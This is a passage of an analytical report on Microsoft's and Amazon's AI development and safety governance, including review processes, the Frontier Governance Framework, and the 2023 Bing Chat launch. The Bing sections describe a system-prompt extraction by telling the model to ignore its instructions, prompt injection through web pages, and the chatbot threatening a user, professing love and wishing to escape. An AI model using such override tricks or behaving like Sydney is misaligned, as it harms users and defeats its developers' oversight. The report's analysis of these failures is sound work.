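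Eric's account shows how ordinary office incentives can damage research. His team found that Amazon's annotators were mislabeling thousands of examples every day. Nobody fixed the problem, because a fix would have taken months of approvals and would not have helped the responsible manager get promoted. Executives also expected research to lead to a product within about a quarter, which discouraged large experiments with uncertain results.

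John Langford's criticism of Microsoft is the opposite of Scott's complaint. Langford helped found AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people in Microsoft Research that moved into Microsoft AI in September 2026. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that the division's leaders believed in scaling and "aggressively not research." He also knew of at least four separate efforts to build model-training systems.

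Langford left Microsoft over this dispute, so his account is one-sided. The duplicated work resembles what Eric saw at Amazon and was probably wasteful. But Microsoft AI has come closer to OpenAI than any earlier Microsoft group, so its preference for scale has not stopped it from catching up in pre-training. Langford may still be right that better ideas would have made the same progress cheaper.

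### Computing power for customers first

Microsoft and Amazon owned enormous numbers of chips, but their researchers had to compete with customers for them. At Microsoft the most important customer was OpenAI. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had accepted that its deal with OpenAI would take scarce computing power from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported.

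At Amazon, Eric's team sometimes had only ordinary processors for work that needed AI chips. In 2024, two of Goldman's sources said that the Alexa team lacked enough of the latest Nvidia chips. The team's model had been trained on only 3 trillion tokens, a fifth as many as Meta's Llama 3. Amazon replied that it had hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Both accounts could be true, since Amazon had the computing power but gave it to other projects, including 13,760 chips for one of its Titan models.

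There is less evidence that in-house chips held anyone back. Amazon trained that Titan model on Nvidia chips, and Google has trained its models on its own TPUs for years.

By 2026, a pre-training run was also cheap compared with these companies' other spending. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 took

16,000 chips × 38 days × 24 hours ≈ 14.6 million chip-hours.

At an assumed price of $10 per chip-hour, that is $146 million. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Microsoft's capital spending in its 2026 financial year at $115.95 billion, about 800 times as much. Experiments, failed runs, post-training and salaries add a great deal to the cost, but Microsoft could clearly afford them.

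### Fear of another Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day and apologized. In November 2022 Meta also took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. Critics had shown that it wrote convincing nonsense.

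Such failures cost a large company more than they cost a startup. In February 2023 Google's new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an advertisement, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Amazon was also cautious with Alexa. A former employee told Goldman that the version Amazon demonstrated in 2023 failed the "go/no-go criteria" for release.

Fear of embarrassment can delay a product, but a company can still train a strong model and keep it private, as Google did with LaMDA. Amazon had no such model, according to the researchers who worked on Alexa's model. The memory of Tay also didn't stop Microsoft from putting an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine in February 2023.

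### Buying instead of building

Once a company can use another lab's model, building its own is worth only the improvement over that model. Suppose an office assistant would earn nothing without a language model, $10 billion a year with a rented one and $11 billion with the company's own. Building the model is then worth $1 billion a year, although having some model is worth at least $10 billion.

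Microsoft's leaders discussed this choice openly. Gates wanted the company to "just do our own," Nadella said in a deposition. Nadella and Scott preferred OpenAI because they thought its work on language models was the most promising. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development." In April 2022 he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company.)

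The expected profits made that risk easier to accept. In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. The contract then made it harder for Microsoft to build its own frontier models because, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), it capped the size of the models the company could train.

Scott's email predates the investment, and his worry was one reason Microsoft invested, so buying access cannot explain why the company first fell behind. Buying access is a much better explanation for why Microsoft stopped training very large models after 2021, when it had already shown that it could.

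### What Google and Meta rule out

Meta is a useful comparison because it had a large research lab and plenty of chips, which it did not have to share with cloud customers. The table shows the four companies' positions in 2023, except in the last row.

| | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profits that a chatbot threatened | Very large | Small | Small | Almost none |
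| Cloud customers competing for chips | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stake in an outside frontier lab | Anthropic | None | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Results with its own models | At the frontier | Close in 2024, behind in 2025 | Mid-range in June 2026 | Behind the best closed models in 2026 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 came close to the best closed models in July 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed developers the next spring. In response, Meta reorganized its AI work and offered some researchers enormous pay. Meta had fallen behind without relying on an outside lab or serving cloud customers, so a rich company can struggle without doing either.

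Google had both obstacles, as well as the most profit to lose, and still reached the frontier. The obstacles therefore aren't sufficient to explain why other companies struggled either. Google also had long experience training large models, and in 2023 it merged its two main AI labs, which reduced their competition for chips. The others may have lacked this combination of experience and a single main lab, though one successful company is weak evidence for a general rule.

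On this evidence, the replacement effect and fear of embarrassment explain late products, and Henderson and Clark's argument explains troubled assistants. None of them accounts well for weak models, and neither does a company-wide lack of money or chips.

No public document shows how much low priority, scarce computing power for researchers, loss of talent and reliance on an outside lab each contributed. At Microsoft, these factors reinforced one another. Backing OpenAI took chips from internal teams, which gave ambitious researchers a reason to leave, and a weaker internal team made OpenAI look even more necessary.

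### What the 2026 models add

Microsoft's recent progress suggests that much of its lag behind frontier developers was a choice, which its contract with OpenAI then reinforced. It finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 less than a year after a new agreement with OpenAI freed it to pursue AGI, although the team from Inflection had been working at Microsoft since March 2024. Ali Farhadi, who now leads the superintelligence team, told Foley that self-sufficiency is a long-term mission (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026).

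But the frontier has moved as well. On the log-perplexity test where Microsoft scored 0.819, OpenAI has a model at about 0.76, which began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Microsoft has therefore covered about 60% of the distance from GPT-4's 0.91 to that model:

(0.91 − 0.819) ÷ (0.91 − 0.76) ≈ 0.61.

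Equal steps on this scale need not mean equal gains in ability, and the last part may be the hardest.

Amazon is the main reason to doubt that choice alone explains why rich companies struggled. No known contract stopped it from building a frontier model, and it had an organization devoted to AGI from 2023. Yet Ergo still trails the best closed models, although concentrating on one flagship seems to have helped. Money and freedom were not enough to close Amazon's gap in three years, but its stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI make it hard to know how seriously it was trying.

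## How Microsoft's responsible AI office reviews systems

A Copilot feature has to pass an internal review before release, whether it runs on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, led by chief responsible AI officer Natasha Crampton, writes the rules for these reviews and reviews the hardest cases itself.

### Who decides what

The Office of Responsible AI grew out of Aether, an advisory committee that Brad Smith and the researcher Eric Horvitz founded in 2016. Aether helped form the office in 2019. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, its members come from research, ethics, law and policy across the company and recommend how to develop and release AI responsibly. Aether can't approve or block a product, but executives have acted on its advice. Horvitz said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up "significant sales" because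 of that advice.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the structure around the office today:

| Part | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Office of Responsible AI | Runs reviews of sensitive uses and advises product teams |
| Division leaders and "responsible AI champions" | Apply the rules day to day inside product groups |
| AI Red Team | Attacks new, high-impact systems to find faults |
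| Responsible AI Council | Oversees the program every quarter; Smith and Kevin Scott lead it, with senior executives from all parts of the business |
| Board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Hears regularly from responsible AI leaders about progress and risks |

Aether does not appear in that description, so it may matter less than it once did. Microsoft describes the office's role in reviews mainly as guidance, so it is unclear whether Crampton can stop a launch that a product executive wants or has to take the dispute to Smith and Scott.

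### From impact assessment to release

Product teams follow the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft first wrote in 2019. Version 2, published in June 2022, set 17 goals under six principles, such as fairness and accountability. Under that version, a product went through four main steps:

1. The team wrote an impact assessment early in development. It listed the intended uses, the people each use would affect, the possible benefits and harms, and ways the system could fail or invite misuse.
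2. The team gathered evidence for each goal that applied. For fairness, it had to measure how well the system worked for different groups of people. For "fit for purpose," it had to show that the system really solved the problem it was meant to solve.
3. If the system met the definition of a sensitive use, the team reported it to the Office of Responsible AI for a separate review.
4. Reviewers checked the evidence before release, and the team updated the assessment when it added new uses.

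Microsoft still uses three triggers for a sensitive-use review. The office reviews a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page, illustrates the first trigger with services a person might be denied, including housing, insurance, education and employment.

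A review can end with approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. In 2019 Reuters reported two cases that Smith described. Microsoft had refused to supply facial recognition for the cars and body cameras of a California law enforcement agency, because errors would have led officers to question too many innocent women and members of minorities. It had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison, a more limited setting.

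### Facial analysis in 2022

Microsoft's Azure Face service shows how the Standard could change a product already on sale. A customer could send it a photograph and receive guesses about the person's age, gender and emotions. An impact assessment would have to consider both a shop measuring customers' reactions and an employer using the same scores to judge job applicants. The employer's use would meet the trigger for life opportunities.

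The emotion scores lacked scientific support. Experts inside and outside Microsoft pointed out that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, and that a facial expression may mean different things across regions and groups. Better software could not fix this, because there was no reliable right answer to check the scores against. Fairness was also a problem. The 2018 study that found high error rates in IBM's software also found that Microsoft's misclassified the sex of 20.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

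In June 2022 Microsoft treated the parts of the service differently:

- It retired the features that inferred emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using them.
- It kept facial recognition, which identifies a person or checks a claimed identity, but limited it to approved customers and uses.
- It left simple functions open to everyone, such as detecting blur or the position of a head.

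Microsoft also kept some of the retired features for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people. The exception makes sense because Microsoft controls how the app uses the results, but could not control how thousands of customers used an open service.

The case is good evidence that the Standard can lead Microsoft to give up a product. The decision came before the European Union banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. But Microsoft had already been selling emotion scores for more than six years, and the feature probably brought in little revenue.

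### The rebuilt Standard and Copilot Cowork

Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. One chapter covers AI that the company develops, and a new one covers its use of other companies' applications. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in particular cases, such as agents or frontier models. Teams answer a few factual questions about a product, and software sends them the requirements for the product's level of risk. Microsoft says this lets it change the rules faster. A team that misdescribes its product could get too light a review, so Microsoft has added quality checks.

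Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through a sensitive-use review. The reviewers and the AI Red Team were most concerned about jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents or web pages, harmful content and mistakes. Microsoft limited Cowork to data the user could already open and made it ask before sending or changing anything the user had not already authorized. Cowork also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Microsoft released it to early users in March 2026 and to all customers in June.

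Those conditions are sensible, but Microsoft reports only that tests found "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks. It doesn't say how often attacks succeeded or what result would have delayed the launch.

### What the case counts leave out

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. At that rate, most reviews have to be fairly routine. The office also handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases, of which over 30% related to agents and nearly 30% involved systems Microsoft was building for particular customers.

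The number of sensitive-use cases has grown steadily. Microsoft counted about 300 in 2023 and more than 900 in total by the end of that year. The total had passed 1,900 by June 2026, which leaves roughly

1,900 − 900 − 450 = 550

for the 18 months between the two periods, or about 370 a year. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before.

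In May 2023 Microsoft reported that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Its first transparency report, a year later, put the total above 400. The 2026 report describes this community in some detail but gives no headcount, so outsiders can't tell whether the number of reviewers has kept up with the number of reviews.

Its account of the reviews also omits how many launches Microsoft refused, delayed or changed, so a high case count could mean either careful scrutiny or a process that approves nearly everything.

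Problems reported after release give some idea of what reviewers miss. Microsoft's security response center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and opened full AI safety or security cases on more than 600 of them. In one case, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual record in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence of harm and fixed the fault.

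### The Frontier Governance Framework

The Standard covers both everyday and severe harms. Microsoft published a separate policy for the most severe harms, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in February 2025. It tracked three dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. The 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* added loss of control and harmful manipulation.

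Microsoft first screens a model on general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, tool use and software engineering. It does this during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment, then at least every six months. A model that does well gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out its full ability by giving it tools or training it further on the dangerous task. They then rate each capability low, medium, high or critical:

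| Capability | Medium | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | Some help for an expert with a known threat | Real help for an expert with a new threat, or for someone with general science training with a known one | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for an unskilled person |
| Cyberattacks | Partly automates planning for an unskilled attacker | Helps a low-to-medium-skilled attacker cause severe disruption | Lets an unskilled attacker exploit major weaknesses, or an expert team defeat hardened targets |
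| Autonomy | A few hours of software work, with human help when things go wrong | Several days of general work, or nearly all coding at expert level | Automates all AI research and development at a fraction of the labor cost |
| Loss of control | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| Manipulation | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set |

Microsoft's ordinary deployment rules apply to models rated low or medium risk. If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft has to add safeguards that bring the risk down to medium, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it can't. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or people they delegate, make the final decision. They also have to judge whether the model's added benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework does not name these officers, but Smith and Scott are the most likely.

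The rule is easiest to apply to weapons, because a model can learn to refuse requests for help with weapons, and much harder to apply to autonomy. Customers want coding agents to work for days without help, which is close to Microsoft's definition of high risk. The company has not explained how it would lower the risk rating without making the product worse.

OpenAI's models mostly fall outside the framework. It covers Microsoft's own frontier models, and models from other companies only if Microsoft fine-tunes them with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it uses

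⅓ × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

nearly half the estimate for all of MAI-Base-1's training. Adding instructions, tools and filters to an OpenAI model comes nowhere near that. Microsoft still reviews the resulting product under the Standard, but it relies mainly on OpenAI to test the model itself for dangerous capabilities, apart from the work of a safety board the two companies set up together.

### Was the framework applied to the MAI models?

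Microsoft promises in the framework to publish a model's risk classification and relevant test results. Its 2026 account of MAI-Thinking-1 includes no such test results and no rating for any tracked capability. It lists harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the main concerns and describes a private preview followed by a public one in August.

One possible reason is that the framework did not apply. It requires screening for models covered by the frontier rules of laws such as the EU's AI Act, and MAI-Thinking-1 may have stayed below the EU's threshold. MAI-Base-2 is almost certainly above it, so Microsoft should have screened that model during and after pre-training. The company does not yet have to publish a rating for MAI-Base-2, because its promise to publish ratings covers only models that it deploys.

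Microsoft's testing of MAI-Thinking-1 is harder to reconcile with an older promise. In its White House commitments, Microsoft (2023) said that independent outside experts would red-team its new and "highly capable" foundation models before release, including for dangerous capabilities. MAI-Thinking-1 had outside red teaming but no structured tests of dangerous capabilities. Microsoft could reply that MAI-Thinking-1 is a mid-range model and so not highly capable, but that will be hard to argue for a model built on MAI-Base-2.

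Legal thresholds based mainly on training compute also work poorly for specialized models. MAI Cyber 2 Flash may be small enough to fall outside the framework's screening, even though Microsoft advertises it as better than GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark.

The company has published more about its image models. Testers attacked MAI-Image-1 first without filters, then with them. They found that an innocent request, such as one for people on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children. They made the child-safety filter stricter, accepting that it would block some harmless pictures. For MAI-Image-2, reviewers checked more than 2,000 generated images by hand. This is useful evidence that MAI models go through ordinary safety reviews, but it doesn't cover risks from weapons or loss of control.

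### A code of conduct for MAI models

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI used *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) to open a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models. Suleyman called the draft a constitution of sorts, using Anthropic's term for the document that guides Claude's behavior. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that the code will guide model development from 2027. MAI-Thinking-1 and the models of November 2026 therefore predate its use.

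Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that a model must not hide its reasoning. A model must also treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if it completes the task. For example, an agent that repaired a program by breaking into another company's server would have failed.

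Herrera (2026) writes in *Microsoft AI chief* that the code also sets out a chain of command, which determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. In OpenAI's version, the company's own rules rank above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions rank above a user's.

Microsoft still has to turn the rule on shutdown into training examples and tests, then decide how often a model may break it in testing and still be released. The Frontier Governance Framework does not set that limit because it has no thresholds for loss of control.

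In an August 2025 essay on AI that seems conscious, Suleyman argued that developers should build AI for people and not "to be a person," because users would come to believe the model has feelings and campaign for its rights. On the Decoder podcast, quoted by techyes.pages.dev, he said that Anthropic's staff had designed Claude in a way that tricked them into seeing glimmers of consciousness. Anthropic treats the question as open. Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy follows Suleyman's approach by requiring products to prevent humanlike behavior and help users avoid emotional entanglement. Such a policy can protect lonely or young users whether or not Suleyman is right about consciousness. But it can't settle whether a model has experiences, and training a model never to claim them would leave less evidence either way.

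Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the code applies to Microsoft's own models but not to those it hosts. This leaves a large gap for customers because Copilot relies heavily on other labs' models. Microsoft can't easily change how another lab trains its models, but it could require similar conduct from those it uses in Copilot.

### An office inside the company

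The main reason to doubt the Office of Responsible AI is that the people who oversee it also want the products to succeed. Scott, who helps lead the council, pressed for the OpenAI investment in 2019. The company laid off its Ethics and Society team in 2023, which showed that management can remove internal critics.

In December 2023, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualized pictures. He urged Microsoft to withdraw it, but the company kept it available. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, asking the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee for an independent review of how the company handled such reports, according to CNBC. Microsoft replied that it had internal channels for employees' concerns. Within days it blocked some of the prompts he had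 identified, so public pressure seems to have worked faster than those channels.

Microsoft defends internal review by saying that reviewers inside the company can change a product while engineers are still designing it, and that senior executives have the power to enforce the changes. An outside inspector might suggest a change like Cowork's approval requirement too late. Microsoft also cites its internal auditors, anonymous reporting and a whistleblower policy that it recently updated to cover AI. Over the past year it worked with ten outside firms on general AI testing and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological weapons.

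Outside testers make it harder to overlook a fault, but Microsoft's own staff choose when to involve them and its executives decide what to do with the results. Suleyman told Herrera that labs should disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. He was more cautious about letting evaluators work permanently inside a lab, as Anthropic had just promised to do. He said companies still had to find a neutral party and agree on what it would do. Meanwhile, Microsoft could take the smaller step of publishing how many launches its own office delayed, changed or stopped each year.

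## The 2023 Bing Chat launch and the joint safety board

Microsoft reviewed Bing Chat, its search chatbot, under the Responsible AI Standard before launching it in February 2023. Within days the chatbot was sending users insults and threats. Because it ran on an OpenAI model, the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board also had a say in its release. Microsoft had already tested the model on the public in India without that board's approval.

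### What the board was meant to approve

Microsoft and OpenAI established the board's procedures in 2021, according to a policy statement Microsoft prepared for the UK's AI safety summit in 2023. A model that reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. The companies' staff gave the board documents on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The review also included a search for capabilities that nobody had noticed. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

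Microsoft did not name the board's members in that statement or explain what happened when the two companies disagreed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's side could stop a Microsoft launch.

The board did sometimes withhold approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes an episode from winter 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

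### The test in India

A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2022 a user there complained of hostile replies from the chatbot. Those replies may have come from GPT-4 or from an older model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made GPT-4's part in the Indian tests public in June 2024. In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished, he said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

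Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Microsoft later confirmed the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Hagey reports that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the missing approval.

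Kokotajlo's information was secondhand, but Microsoft's confirmation supports the most important part of it. Microsoft told the UK summit that the joint board's procedures dated from 2021 and covered GPT-4 among other models, which is hard to reconcile with Shaw's mention of a predecessor. The board may have changed its name or form after 2021. Either way, the companies had a joint review process when the Indian test took place.

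### A search engine with hidden instructions

Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and let people in gradually from a waiting list. Sources told The Verge that Microsoft had planned the announcement for late February but moved it forward to counter Google's Bard. In mid-March, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running on an early version of GPT-4 all along, Fortune (2023) reported.

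Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains how the system worked. Each time a user wrote something, the software combined four pieces of text and sent them to the model:

- the user's new message
- the recent conversation
- the top results of a web search
- hidden instructions from Microsoft, called the metaprompt

The metaprompt contained instructions for the model, such as to answer in the user's language and base its answers on the search results. Separate filters checked messages and answers for harmful content.

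Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the model to reveal its hidden instructions within about a day by telling it to ignore what it had been told before. In an exchange with the Associated Press, the chatbot brought up the name Sydney unprompted, then denied it, then quoted the rule against revealing it (Fortune, 2023).

### How the model drifted from its instructions

A language model receives all this text as one long sequence of tokens. Post-training can teach it to give the developer's instructions priority, but nothing in the design guarantees that it will. The model didn't lose the metaprompt during a long conversation, because the software sent it again every time. The conversation around it simply kept growing. Suppose the instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each exchange adds 300. Leaving out search results, the instructions' share of the text is

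after 3 exchanges: 1,000 / 1,900 ≈ 53%

after 20 exchanges: 1,000 / 7,000 ≈ 14%.

A smaller share does not necessarily mean less influence, and the content of the conversation probably matters more. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text in the way it is going. If the last 20 messages read like a quarrel or a romance, the most likely next message does too. The chatbot's own replies also become part of the conversation, so one strange answer makes another more likely.

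The model also took in text from web pages, which exposed it to prompt injection through commands hidden in a page. Even ordinary pages could cause trouble, because once people had published Sydney's rules and written about its outbursts, a search could bring that material into a new conversation.

### Threats and a declaration of love

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had posted the chatbot's hidden rules online. When he asked it what it knew about him, it found his posts and called him a threat to its security and privacy. A few messages later it wrote that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first." It could only search the web and write text, so it could not carry out the threat, but no one could expect a user to know that.

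Another user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, so the film was not out yet, and demanded an apology when the user corrected it. The blogger Dmitri Brereton found that Bing had also misreported figures from the clothing company Gap's accounts in Microsoft's launch demonstration.

The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, who chatted with Bing for about two hours. The newspaper published his account on February 16. The chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also claimed that he was not happily married. This was not typical use, because Roose had steered it toward strange subjects by asking about its hidden "shadow self." But he had not asked it to fall in love with him, and it kept returning to the subject.

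### The limits on conversation length

GeekWire reported that Microsoft published an account of Bing Chat's first week the night before Roose's article appeared. In that post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft wrote that 71% of users had given the AI answers a thumbs up. It also acknowledged that conversations of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or provoke replies outside the "designed tone." Microsoft said this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone.

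On February 17 Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, each made up of a question and a reply, and began clearing the history at the end of every conversation. It then relaxed the limits step by step:

| Date in 2023 | Exchanges per conversation | Exchanges per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 7 | No limit | No limit |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| Late February | 6 | 60 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
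| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By March 31 | 20 | 200 |

The later figures come from Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, Digital Trends (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Microsoft also added a choice of three tones, from "Precise" to "Creative." It planned to give the model four times as much web material for factual questions, such as those about company accounts.

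Limiting the length of a conversation stops it from drifting far, but doesn't make the model better at following instructions. A limit would not have prevented the threat to von Hagen, which came within a few exchanges. By the end of March, Microsoft allowed conversations longer than the 15 questions at which it had first noticed trouble, so it had presumably also improved the model or the filters.

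### Why it went wrong

Microsoft brought its launch event forward because of competition from Google. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing so early, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* adds that the warning specifically mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. Haste alone doesn't explain why Microsoft left conversation length unlimited, since a limit took only days to introduce.

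A better explanation is that Microsoft did too little testing of long conversations. It had begun red teaming GPT-4 with OpenAI in the late summer of 2022 and put Bing itself through many more rounds, some of them imitating ordinary use. Yet by its own account it learned about the drift only during the preview. Only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages, so testers could easily have neglected them, but at that rate a million conversations would include 10,000 of that length.

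Weak post-training is a plausible explanation but harder to check. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in ChatGPT in March 2023, and that version caused no scandal comparable to the one over Bing, which used an earlier version. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT's GPT-4 did not search the web at first and OpenAI had seen what happened to Bing. Microsoft's engineers may also have had limited means of correcting the model. Most of the company's teams had no access to the model's code or parameters, according to Lokmat Times, which also drew on the Journal's report.

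Unclear authority between the two companies best explains the Indian test. Microsoft went ahead without an approval it was supposed to have, and the board apparently did not pursue the matter. The February launch was different because, by Shaw's account, the joint reviewers had approved it. They may have focused on dangerous capabilities and paid less attention to a hostile tone.

OpenAI's own handling of safety approvals later came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the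 case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict is little evidence of how the company handled safety reviews.

The most avoidable mistake was probably failing to act on complaints from India. After the launch, a Microsoft executive wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." According to Semafor, he later acknowledged to critics that his team had missed some cases. The November complaint would have given any reviewer who saw it a good reason to test for hostile replies before February.

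### Microsoft's defence of public testing

Microsoft argued in its first-week post that it had to build a product like this in the open because the work "can't be done solely in the lab." Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said things like Roose's conversation would be "impossible to discover in the lab." This is partly true. A few hundred testers will not think of everything that millions of users try, and the waiting list did limit how many people encountered the faults before Microsoft responded.

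But Scott's claim is too strong. By April 2023 Microsoft was using a second AI system to simulate users in conversations with Bing, following templates that Microsoft's experts had written. GPT-4 then labeled the harmful conversations, using guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely matched people's. Simulated users are less inventive than real ones, but they can continue a conversation for as long as the tester wants.

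Public testing also raises a question of consent. People who joined the February preview had signed up for an unfinished product, but the users in India reportedly did not know they were trying GPT-4. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticized testing such systems "in the wild" and called for more systematic regulation. Microsoft's defence is much weaker for India, where it had neither the users' informed consent nor the board's approval.

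### Later reviews, and what became of the board

By October 2023 Microsoft was introducing a process for its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product groups, to test every generative AI product it classed as high risk. Testers were to try the same prompt several times, since a model that answers safely once may not do so the next time. They were also to look for harmful answers to users with no bad intentions, which had been a large part of Bing's problems. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists "deployment safety" for generative AI as a separate release process, alongside the reviews of sensitive uses.

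It is unclear whether the joint board still operates after the contract changes of October 2025 and April 2026. The expert panel created in 2025 did not replace it, because the panel's job was to verify a claim of AGI, not to check whether a model was safe to release. The case for a joint board is also weaker now that OpenAI can sell its models on any cloud, since it would be odd for Microsoft to help decide whether a model may appear on Amazon's. But Microsoft still puts OpenAI's models into Copilot, and if the board has lapsed, no joint body is responsible for acting when the two companies disagree about a release.

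## Amazon's responsible AI controls, from Rekognition to Bedrock

Microsoft could limit Bing Chat within days because it ran the whole service. Amazon mostly sells AI to other organizations, which choose their own uses and settings, so its controls depend heavily on what customers do. This dependence first caused a public dispute over Rekognition, a service AWS launched in 2016 that analyzes faces and compares them with a customer's collection of photographs.

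### The test on members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members to someone who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress.

The error rate depends on what one counts:

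28 ÷ 535 ≈ 5.2% of the people

28 ÷ (535 × 25,000) = 28 ÷ 13,375,000 ≈ 2 in a million comparisons.

The first figure is more relevant to someone whose face the police search for, although the second makes Rekognition look extremely accurate. Each search makes thousands of comparisons, any of which could produce an error. If the errors were independent, the same software searching a million photographs would wrongly match about 88% of people to at least one photograph.

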